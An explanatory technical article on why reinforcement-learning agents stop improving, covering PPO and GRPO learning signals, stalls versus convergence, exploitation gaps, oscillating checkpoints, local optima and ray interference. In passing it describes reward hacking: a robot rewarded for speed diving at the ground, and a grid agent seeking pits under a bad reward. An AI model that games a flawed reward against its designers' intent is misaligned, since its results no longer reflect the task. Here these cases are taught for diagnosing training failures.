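# Why reinforcement-learning agents stop improving: stalls, collapses and lost learning signals

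## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts itself to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Engineers have used it to train simulated and real robots, programs that play Go and the video game Dota, and more recently language models that solve mathematics problems or operate software tools. Training often goes well for a while, but then the agent's score flattens or falls long before the agent has mastered the task. The causes vary widely, but most can be traced to one quantity, the part of each update that turns differences in reward into changes in behaviour.

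### A robot that must walk to a target

One example of an agent is a simulated humanoid robot with a fixed target some distance away. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained a similar robot to run to a target, but theirs moved to a new place every 200 time steps, or sooner if the robot reached it.

The *state* $s$ is a complete description of the situation at one time step. For the robot, it consists of the joint angles, their velocities and the position of the target. The *action* $a$ is what the agent does next, which for the robot is the forces it applies at its joints. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network that computes it. For a robot, the network usually outputs the centre of a bell curve, and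 a standard deviation $\sigma$ sets how widely the actions scatter around it. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

An *episode* runs from a starting state until the robot reaches the target, falls over or runs out of time. A recorded episode is a *rollout*. At every step the environment pays a reward $r_t$, perhaps 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A programmer writes that function, and the agent learns from the *written reward*, whatever the programmer had in mind. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

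$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its face value.

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and follows the policy after that. The difference is the *advantage*:

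$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, describes an action's advantage as how much better it is than an action picked at random from the policy. Suppose the robot reaches the target on 40 percent of attempts when it starts from a forward tilt. The value of that state is 0.4, ignoring discounting. If planting the left foot raises the chance to 70 percent, its advantage is 0.3. An action that lowers the chance to 30 percent has an advantage of −0.1. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy chooses each action.

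### From reward to update

Some methods learn action values and let those values decide the behaviour. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins developed in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after each step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the step size, between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state, and the update moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Updating one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the agent learn before an episode has ended, but an error in one estimate can spread to others. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

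Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Schulman and colleagues give the most common estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $\hat A_t$ estimates the chosen action's advantage. The gradient beside it is the direction in weight space that makes that action more likely. Dividing the sum by $N$ gives an average over a batch of $N$ recorded steps. Each step therefore pushes the weights towards making its action more likely if the action turned out better than usual, and less likely if it turned out worse. This average of the gradient of the action's log-probability times the estimated advantage is the *learning signal*. A training update often includes other terms, such as a bonus for random behaviour or a penalty for straying from an earlier model, which can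 keep changing the weights when the learning signal is zero.

Why use the advantage when the return itself would do? Subtracting any amount $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient alone, because the probabilities sum to one:

$$\sum_a b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Giving every action in a state an extra 1,000 points would therefore teach the agent nothing about which action to prefer. But it would add a lot of noise, which subtracting a good baseline removes.

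**Actor-critic methods** learn that baseline. The policy network is the actor, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates $V(s)$. After each step, the critic's estimates give the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is positive when the outcome was better than the critic had predicted. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this error as a one-step estimate of the advantage. It is much less noisy than a full return, but errors in the critic make it inaccurate. Most implementations combine the errors from many steps, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda = 0$ relies entirely on the critic's estimate for the next state and $\lambda = 1$ relies on the rewards actually received.

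**PPO**, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, is the actor-critic method that Schulman and colleagues proposed. It reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. After the first of these the data come from a slightly outdated policy, so PPO weights each action by the *importance ratio* $\rho_t$, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data, and maximises

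$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t\,\hat A_t.$$

If the advantage is positive, $m_t$ is the ratio $\rho_t$ capped at $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, $m_t$ is the ratio with a floor of $1-\epsilon$. This limit is the *clip*. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20 percent if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20 percent if its advantage is negative. The clip works on one side only, so the gradient stays nonzero where the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, and updates can still correct the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same method without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below its initial random policy.

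**GRPO**, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, does away with the critic. In a language model the critic is typically a network about as large as the model itself, and since the reward often arrives only at the last token, an accurate value for every earlier token is hard to learn. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the alternative: sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question, score them, and use the group as its own baseline,

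$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this same number. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the other three earn 0, each token of the right answer gets about 1.73 and each token of the others gets about −0.58. With groups of 64, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The method keeps PPO's importance ratio and clip, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and changes only the advantage.

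Dividing by the standard deviation is open to dispute. *Follow the Winners* (2026) notes that it gives too much credit to answers whose rewards barely differ and too little to good answers in a group whose rewards vary widely, which is why a variant named Dr. GRPO leaves it out. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), which tries GRPO on classical control tasks, points out that the method also doesn't separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. If the robot stumbles halfway and still reaches the target, the stumble gets the same positive advantage as every good step.

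### Four ways the signal fails

The learning signal can vanish because **the actions do not vary**. Take a single decision between two actions, where the better one pays $\Delta$ more than the other. The policy picks the better action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the softmax rule for two options. The better action then has an advantage of $(1-p)\Delta$ and a log-probability gradient of $1-p$. For the worse action the two numbers are $-p\Delta$ and $-p$. Weighting each product by how often the action occurs gives

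$$p\,(1-p)^2\Delta + (1-p)\,p^2\Delta = p(1-p)\Delta.$$

With a reward gap of 1, the gradient is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. An agent that is nearly always wrong therefore learns about 25 times more slowly than one that is right half the time, which is why escaping a poor policy can take so long. Sampling makes this worse, because at $p = 0.01$ a batch of 64 attempts has a 53 percent chance of not containing the better action. The gradient is just as small at $p = 0.99$, where the agent has almost nothing left to learn.

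*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The entropy of a choice between two actions is 0.69 at even odds and 0.06 at 99 to 1. PPO's objective can include an entropy bonus to keep the agent trying alternatives. With a bell-curve policy, as $\sigma$ shrinks, the robot compares only nearly identical movements, so it can detect little beyond the local slope of the reward. But the log-probability gradient of each sampled action grows like $1/\sigma$. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that PPO's gradient then grows without limit, provided, in effect, that the advantage estimates don't shrink along with $\sigma$. A narrow bell-curve policy can therefore produce very large updates where a nearly certain two-action policy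 would produce almost none.

The signal also vanishes when **the outcomes do not vary**. Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, and it falls in a different way every time. Its actions vary, but every return is 0. In GRPO, the numerator of the advantage is then zero for the whole group, as it is when every attempt succeeds. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80 percent of prompts gave no gradient for this reason. A critic can hide the problem for a time, because its errors make the estimated advantages differ even when the rewards are the same.

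In other runs actions and outcomes both vary and **the network cannot turn the gradient into changed behaviour**. Let $z$ be the policy network's outputs, $J$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, and $g$ the learning signal as measured at the outputs. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the outputs by roughly

$$\Delta z \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} g.$$

If $JJ^{\top}$ is close to zero, the policy barely changes, however clear $g$ is. If $JJ^{\top}$ has only a few large directions, the policy can move only along those. Units that output zero for every input the agent meets can cause either problem, because they pass no gradient back. *Plasticity loss* is the general term for a trained network's reduced ability to fit new targets.

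The fourth trouble is **a signal that is large but wrong**. If the critic overestimates the value of a state, every action leading there gets a positive advantage. An importance ratio far from 1 can let a few stale samples dominate a batch. The weights then change, often quickly, and performance gets worse. A signal can also be accurate for the written reward but wrong for the task, for example if the robot is rewarded for forward speed and learns to dive at the ground. None of these problems can be detected from the size of the gradient.

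### Why long tasks are harder

All four troubles get worse as episodes get longer, in part because credit has to be assigned across more steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting reduces a reward 500 steps away to 0.7 percent of its original size. In the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores one number per state and action, the first arrival at the target raises the value of the last action only. The second arrival by the same route raises the value of the action before it, so a 500-step route takes 500 arrivals to raise the value of its first action. Blending many steps helps only to a limited extent. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, a surprise 100 steps later enters the advantage at 0.2 percent of its size, and the critic's estimates have to account for the rest.

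Methods that use the whole return avoid this delay but spread the credit across many actions. In *DeepSeekMath*, all the tokens in an answer, up to 1,024, received the same advantage, although perhaps a dozen determined whether the answer was right. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewards at the end of each reasoning step, which give tokens before and after a mistake different advantages. *GR2PO* (2026), which applies group comparison to continuous robot control, uses baselines for each time step. Both approaches need a reliable measure of progress before the task ends, which many long tasks lack.

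The other difficulty is that the agent's policy determines which data it sees. A program learning to label photographs gets the same photographs however badly it does, but the robot sees only the states it reaches. If it must make 100 correct steps in a row and gets each one right with probability 0.95, it completes the walk about once in 170 attempts. At 200 steps it succeeds about once in 28,500, so a batch of a few thousand rollouts will most likely contain no success at all. A robot that always falls by step 20 collects no data about later steps, however many episodes it runs under the same policy.

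## Telling a stalled agent from a finished one

A robot that falls by step 20 in every episode and a robot that reaches its target in every episode both have flat learning curves, though the second robot's curve is higher. We could use the height to tell whether an agent has stalled or finished if we knew how high the curve could go, but for most tasks we don't know that.

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the written reward, and $J^*$ is the highest value any policy can reach. An agent is in a *stall* when $J(\pi)$ stays roughly constant below $J^*$. A *regression* is a fall in $J(\pi)$ after it has risen, and a *collapse* is a large and lasting regression. An agent with $J(\pi) = J^*$ has *converged to the true optimum* if its behaviour also does the task as well as possible, or *converged to the optimum of a bad written reward* if its behaviour is not what the designer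 wanted.

Of the four outcomes, only a regression can be recognised from the shape of the curve. The other three can all produce the same flat line, but a stalled agent needs better training, an agent with a bad reward needs a new reward, and a finished agent needs nothing. Comparing the agent's return with the optimal return, $J^*$, shows whether it has stalled. Comparing the optimal behaviour with the task then shows whether the reward is bad.

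### A grid small enough to solve

Both comparisons are easy in a toy problem. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a five-by-five grid from the top-left corner to a goal in the bottom-right. Two cells are walls and two are pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, falling into a pit gives −10, and either ends the episode. Any other move gives −0.1. The agent uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.95$ and takes a random action 30 percent of the time.

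On a grid this small a computer can find the optimum exactly by *value iteration*. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces the value of each cell with that of its best move,

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\right],$$

until the numbers stop changing. The computer needs to know all the rewards and moves in advance, but it has nothing to explore and so can't miss anything. With the original rewards, the start cell has a value of 6.38 and the best route reaches the goal in eight moves. Jueng used this solution to check the learner. After 50,000 episodes in each of 10 runs with different random seeds, the learned choice was optimal in 98.5 percent of the cells on average. The remaining errors lay far from the start, in cells the agent rarely visited.

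Jueng then changed the reward for falling into a pit. The agent learned to walk into a pit in all 10 runs with a reward of +5 and in all 10 with +20, so someone watching would see no difference between the two agents.

The arithmetic differs, though. The goal takes seven ordinary moves and a final one that pays 10. A pit is only four moves away, so reaching it takes three ordinary moves and a final one that pays the pit reward $R$:

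$$V_{\text{goal}} = -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{6} 0.95^k + 0.95^7 \cdot 10 = 6.38,$$

$$V_{\text{pit}} = -0.1\sum_{k=0}^{2} 0.95^k + 0.95^3 R \approx -0.285 + 0.857R.$$

The two are equal at $R = 7.774$, which is also where Jueng located the switch by trying successive values.

| Pit reward | Value of the goal route | Value of the pit route | Optimal policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | goal |
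| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | goal | pit |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | pit |

At +5 the agent has stalled, earning 4.00 when it could earn 6.38 under the reward as written. At +20 it has found the optimum of the written reward, but the reward itself is bad.

When falling into a pit earns a reward of +5, the agent stalls because it explores too little. Every route to the goal crosses the diagonal of five cells that lie four moves from the start, and two of those cells are pits. Once the agent has fallen into a pit and received the reward, Q-learning raises the value of the moves that led there, so the agent usually heads that way. Jueng reports that 100 percent of the training episodes ended in a pit, which left the agent with practically no experience of the goal. A much longer run should eventually find the goal, because with 30 percent random actions each of the four moves has at least a 7.5 percent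 chance in every cell. Under the original rewards, even an agent that acted entirely at random during training learned the best route, though more slowly, which suggests that more exploration would also help the +5 agent find the goal. At +20, more exploration would not change the agent's behavior, because the pit gives the highest return.

Jueng first attributed the +5 result to reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly written reward, but corrected the diagnosis after computing the optimum. The same mistake is easy to make with a larger agent, because odd behaviour looks like a clever way to exploit the reward.

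The discount can also make a finished agent look stalled. Without discounting, the goal route earns 9.3 and the pit route $R - 0.3$, so the pit is better only when $R$ is above 9.6. Suppose $R = 8.5$. An agent trained with $\gamma = 0.95$ then maximises its discounted return by choosing the pit, but a plot of undiscounted returns, the usual kind, would show it earning 8.2 when 9.3 was available. With $\gamma = 0$, where only the next reward counts, Jueng's agent never solved the original task.

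### Larger tasks with a known optimum

Some tasks much larger than a five-by-five grid can be solved exactly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, enumerated every state of 155 deterministic tasks taken from Atari games, Procgen game levels and MiniGrid mazes. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps on 95 of them and failed to on the other 60. On 24 of those 60, the agent could have acted optimally by always choosing the action that gives the highest average return when all later moves are random, although measuring those averages may take many attempts.

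An agent that had not reached the optimum by step 5 million may still have been improving, so missing it does not prove a stall. Enumeration also works badly for long tasks. Episodes ran for at most 200 steps, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to shorten some to keep the number of states manageable.

Another approach is to choose the answer and build the task around it. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, start from a value function $V^*$ and a policy, then construct the physics and the costs so that both are optimal. With $c$ as the cost of a step, which the agent tries to keep low, the construction has to satisfy

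$$c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) \ge 0$$

for every state and action, with equality for the action the policy picks. No action can then beat $V^*$, and the policy attains it. The learning agent never sees the solution, which serves only to score it afterwards.

One of these tasks is a vehicle whose controls act with a delay over 700 steps. PPO came close to the known optimum there, while four other common algorithms (A2C, SAC, TD3 and DDPG) stayed far from it. On a simulated arm that started from random positions, TD3 came closest. When the arm always started from the same position, PPO came closest and TD3 fell well behind. An ordinary benchmark could have produced the same rankings, but it wouldn't have shown whether the winner could still improve. The method applies only to tasks built for the purpose, so it can show which algorithms tend to stall but not whether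 a particular run on an existing robot has stalled.

### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) uses the best behaviour an agent has produced as a substitute for the optimum when the optimum can't be computed. If the agent's best episodes are far better than its average, it has found good behaviour but fails to repeat it, which Berseth treats as a failure of exploitation. If its best episodes are no better than its average, it has found nothing better to learn from, so the problem is exploration.

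The measure comes in three versions. In a deterministic task, the best single sequence of actions ever recorded will earn the same return when someone replays it. For other tasks, Berseth sorts the episodes by return and averages the top 5 percent:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} G(\tau_i), \qquad k = \frac{|D|}{20},$$

where $G(\tau_i)$ is the return of the $i$-th best episode and $D$ is the set of episodes. $D$ can contain everything since training began or only recent experience. The recent version is fairer, because an algorithm that stores past experience can still train on it. The gap is $\hat J - J(\pi)$.

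Berseth ran PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, with four random seeds per experiment. The tasks included Atari games, simplified Atari games from MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and simulated robots such as HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah showed little gap between the agent's best experience and its policy's average performance. On many of the harder games, the best experience was two to three times as good as the average. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, the average stayed near zero while the top 5 percent of episodes scored far higher. In many tasks, the gap did not shrink with further training.

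To combine results from games with different scoring scales, Berseth divides each gap by the distance between the best experience and the untrained policy. A result of 0 means the agent matches its best episodes, and 1 means it is no better than when it started. The figure was about 0.68 across five representative Atari games, so the agents had kept roughly a third of the improvement reached in their best episodes.

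Berseth also added random network distillation, an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Returns rose, but the best episodes improved more than the average did, so the gap between them grew. Larger networks also widened the gap, which grew on HalfCheetah as Berseth increased the number of layers from 4 to 256.

### Is poor exploitation the larger problem?

Berseth concludes that exploitation often limits these agents more than exploration does, and that research should turn to optimisation. This follows only if the agent can consistently earn the top-5-percent return and its average return reflects what it has learned. The gap between these two returns must also result from a failure to learn, and must be larger than the return lost to poor exploration.

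An agent's best episodes may have been lucky, in which case it could not reliably repeat them. Suppose a policy is already optimal and its returns are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The top 5 percent then average about $\mu + 2.06\sigma$, which is about twice the mean if $\sigma$ is half the mean and about three times the mean if $\sigma$ equals the mean. Chance alone can therefore produce gaps as large as Berseth's between an optimal agent's best and average returns.

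*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that high returns can mislead. In its example, a safe action always returns 1, while one of the gambles returns 1 about half of the time but averages −2.5. An agent that imitates the episodes that returned 1 will take the gamble a third of the time and earn −0.17 on average, and more data does not help. The paper proposes grouping episodes by what the agent did, leaving out anything that depended on chance, and averaging the returns within each group. The gamble then scores −2.5 and the safe action 1. Berseth's estimator could use the best group average in the same way.

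The luck objection is weaker in deterministic tasks, where an agent can repeat a good episode exactly. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the Atari games used to test DQN are deterministic once the game has picked one of 30 starting states. Berseth replayed the best action sequences in deterministic MinAtar games and found that they beat the learned policies, which rules out luck in the environment for those games.

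The average return can understate what a DQN agent has learned, because it includes the random actions the agent takes to explore. In MinAtar Breakout, these actions knocked the agent off good paths. Without them, the policy came close to the top 5 percent of all its episodes, so much of the apparent failure to exploit came from deliberate exploration. Space Invaders gives Berseth stronger evidence of a failure to exploit. Berseth notes in an online summary that a large difference remained in that game between the best replayed episode and the policy without random actions.

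Even a real gap may come from very small mistakes. If the robot on its 100-step walk gets 3 percent of its steps wrong, it arrives in 4.8 percent of its attempts. With a reward of 1 for arriving, its top 5 percent of episodes average 0.95 and its overall average is 0.048, a twentyfold gap. The result with the exploration bonus is ambiguous for another reason. The agent maximises the game score plus the bonus, so it may give up points to visit new places, and its average score then understates how well it has learned to maximise the combined reward. The experiment with deeper networks supports Berseth better, because it changed only the network and the gap still grew.

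The comparison with exploration is the weakest step. The total shortfall splits into two parts,

$$J^* - J(\pi) = (J^* - \hat J) + (\hat J - J(\pi)).$$

The first bracket is the return lost by never finding the best behaviour, and the second is Berseth's gap. In many of the tasks, that gap was larger than the agent's total improvement since the start of training. But nobody can say which bracket is larger without knowing $J^*$.

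Jueng's grid has a known $J^*$, so it shows what the estimator would miss. At +5, the agent's best episodes and its policy both return 4.7 without discounting, while reaching the goal would return 9.3. The gap is close to zero, and the entire shortfall comes from exploration. At +20, the best episodes and the policy both return 19.7, so the gap is again close to zero, but there is no shortfall. A small gap can therefore occur with either a stalled agent or a finished one. A large gap in a deterministic task is much more informative, because the better episode can be replayed, which proves that the policy is below the optimum.

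### Policies that oscillate

Comparing policies over many episodes instead of one removes most of the effect of luck. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, and tested each run's successive policies from the same 500 starting states. Many runs improved, got worse and recovered, so the last policy was often not the best.

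They measure the loss at iteration $t$ as

$$\delta_t = \frac{J(\pi_t^*) - J(\pi_t)}{J(\pi_t^*) - \min\{J(\pi_t),\, \bar J_t\}},$$

where $\pi_t^*$ is the best policy so far and $\bar J_t$ is the average return of all policies so far. A value of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and 1 means that it has fallen to the run's average or below. The median was 0.02 for a lunar lander and 0.44 for Walker2d, a two-legged robot. At a typical point in a Walker2d run, then, the current policy had lost 44 percent of the best policy's lead over the average.

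The choice of which saved copy of the policy, or *checkpoint*, to keep therefore matters. Some software returns the last one by default. Other programs pick the checkpoint with the best recent training episodes, or pause training to test checkpoints on separate episodes. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared all three methods. The training-based choice used 50 recent episodes. Separate testing used five episodes per checkpoint and added about 20 percent to the resources needed for learning. Leaving out ties, separate testing found a better policy than the last checkpoint in 66 percent of cases where the loss $\delta_t$ was below 0.25, 95 percent where it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and all cases where it was higher. Across the same three ranges, it beat the training-based choice in 75, 88 and 92 percent of cases. Training episodes were less useful because a recent average mixes several policies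 and because the updates had already used the same data.

For the lunar lander, the last checkpoint was usually good enough, so extra tests would have been wasted. Separate testing is worthwhile for a run that swings widely, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores again favours checkpoints that scored well by luck, so the selected checkpoint needs testing on new episodes before anyone reports its score. Echevarrieta and colleagues did this by evaluating the policies from different starting states than the ones used to select them.

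An agent that oscillates between good and poor policies can also look stalled. Many published learning curves show a moving average, which can flatten these swings into a nearly horizontal line. The individual checkpoint scores would show that the agent had reached better behaviour and lost it, perhaps several times. Keeping the best checkpoint recovers that behaviour, but the agent may still be far below $J^*$.

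## Policies that no small change improves

A policy-gradient update compares the current policy only with policies very close to it. If all of those are worse, training stops, even if a distant policy would be much better. A *degenerate equilibrium* is a poor policy that no small change improves or, when several agents learn together, that no change by one agent alone improves.

A flat learning curve can also have milder causes than a true *local optimum*, where every nearby policy earns the same return or less and only a large change can help. At a *saddle point* the gradient is also zero, but some directions increase the return, and noise in the updates will eventually push the weights along one of them. In a *nearly flat region* the gradient points the right way but is tiny, so the agent escapes if training runs long enough, though that may take too long to be practical.

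*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) plots a true local optimum for a pendulum that must balance upright. The policy applied a torque of $\theta$ times the pendulum's angle, where $\theta$ was its only adjustable number. The cost of each step was the squared angle plus the squared torque. Over 200 steps, the average cost was lowest near $\theta = -0.1$, but it had a second dip near $\theta = 0$, where the pendulum hangs down and the policy applies little or no torque. Gradient descent that starts in the second dip stays there. This dip became more pronounced as episodes grew longer, because the pendulum had more time to accumulate cost far from upright. Lengthening episodes gradually during training can therefore help.

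### How long a bad policy lasts

Take again the choice between two actions, where the better one pays $\Delta$ more and has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. With small steps, $\theta$ grows at the rate of the gradient, $p(1-p)\Delta$. A change in $\theta$ then changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \Delta\, p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. One factor of $p$ arises because the agent rarely tries the better action. The other arises because the softmax turns a given change in $\theta$ into only a small change in a probability that is already small. While $p$ is small, $(1-p)^2$ is close to 1 and the equation gives $1/p_0 - 1/p(t) \approx \Delta t$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability. The agent therefore needs a time of about $1/(\Delta p_0)$ to reach even odds. The exact answer is

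$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer every time, even when the learner would not have chosen it, so $\theta$ grows at the rate $1-p$. The waiting time then grows only with the logarithm of $1/p_0$.

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to even odds, policy gradient with $\Delta = 1$ | Time to even odds, supervised learning |
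|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

With a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.001 needs about 10,000 updates, even if it knows every gradient exactly.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that with exact gradients and any number of actions, the shortfall after $t$ updates is at most proportional to $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. Since $c$ is never zero, the policy eventually reaches the best action, and the bad policy lies in a flat region rather than at a local optimum. But with three or more actions, $c$ can be far below the best action's starting probability.

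In one example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94 percent of its probability on the worst action. With 5 percent on the best action and 1 percent on the middle one, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Swapping those two percentages increased the number of updates needed to more than 7,000. After the swap, the agent samples the middle action five times as often as the best, so the middle action comes to dominate the policy and the best one becomes even rarer.

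After that, the worst action helps keep the agent on the middle one. Suppose the probabilities are 1, 94 and 5 percent, from best to worst. The average reward is 0.861, so the middle action has a positive advantage of 0.039. Because the agent picks it almost every time, its logit, the score that the softmax converts into a probability, grows about 26 times as fast as the best action's. Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The wait can be much longer when a task involves many decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks with discounts above 0.96 on which softmax policy gradient takes exponential time to get even moderately close to the optimum.

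Mei and Osband multiply each term of the gradient by a weight that depends on the product of the action's advantage and $-\log \pi(a)$, which is large for rare actions. Rare actions that turned out badly then contribute almost nothing, so they no longer help keep the middle action's probability high. To test this, they first trained an image classifier for up to 10,000 steps to give one wrong digit for every image. After 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with their update, the error was about the same however long the bad training had lasted. With ordinary policy gradient, longer bad training left a higher error.

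The new update can also create a degenerate equilibrium. Suppose an action earns a reward of 10 in one state and −100 in another, equally common state, and a single weight sets its probability in both. Ordinary policy gradient drives that probability to zero, the best available value. The strictest form of the new update ignores every action with a negative advantage, so it makes no direct use of the −100 reward. The probability settles at 1/11, and the agent loses an average of about 4.1 points per attempt.

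### One skill at a time

Ordinary policy gradient has its own trouble with shared weights. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed an agent that sees one of two signals and earns 1 for choosing the matching action. Each signal has its own weight, but a third weight favours one of the actions whatever the signal. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of a correct choice for each signal, and let $u_k = J_k(1-J_k)$. Under exact gradients,

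$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt} = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2.$$

The shared weight produces the negative term. If the agent starts at 10 percent on signal 1 and 40 percent on signal 2, $J_2$ rises at a rate of 0.094 while $J_1$ falls at a rate of 0.005. The agent gets worse at signal 1 until it has nearly mastered signal 2. By then, correct answers to signal 1 are so rare that they give almost no gradient. At $J_1 = 0.01$ and $J_2 = 0.99$, total performance improves about 450 times more slowly than at the start. The point $J_1 = 0$, $J_2 = 1$ is a saddle point, and runs that pass close to it plateau for a long time before improving again.

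In *ray interference*, progress on one part of a task undoes progress on another and leaves too little useful data to recover quickly. With eight signals and eight actions, the agent typically learned roughly three signals together and the rest one at a time. The learning curve looked like a staircase, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer.

The staircase depends on both the shared weight and the agent's control over its data. Plateaus largely disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each signal separate weights. They also disappeared when a uniformly random policy collected the data. If the skills in a larger task are known, one can check for ray interference by plotting each skill separately and looking for some that stall while others improve. Schaul and colleagues suspect that ray interference explains plateaus in Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must collect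 pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes eat them. They did not test this, and they point out that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

Language models show a similar pattern. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer test problems within 256 attempts than they had before training. Over the same period, training lowered the probability of correct solutions the models used to produce. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve but lost the ability to solve others. Training on problems with low-probability solutions reduced this loss of ability.

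The gains in *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) also shrank as training covered more tasks, from 27.4 percent with one task to 3.3 percent with 107. The paper attributes this to varied tasks diluting the reward signal, which could happen without interference. According to *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), the variation among a model's answers to the same prompt limits how strongly one task's gradient can affect another task under GRPO, so interference should be small. But small losses can still add up over many updates, and the decline that Nguyen and colleagues measured took hundreds of steps.

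### A cheetah on its back

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward quickly. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a run in which it learned to move along on its back. Irpan guesses that the robot first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and soon fell forward every time. It then found that pushing off hard as it fell produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it always landed on its back, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running on its feet would have earned more under the same reward, so the robot had stalled rather than exploited a bad reward.

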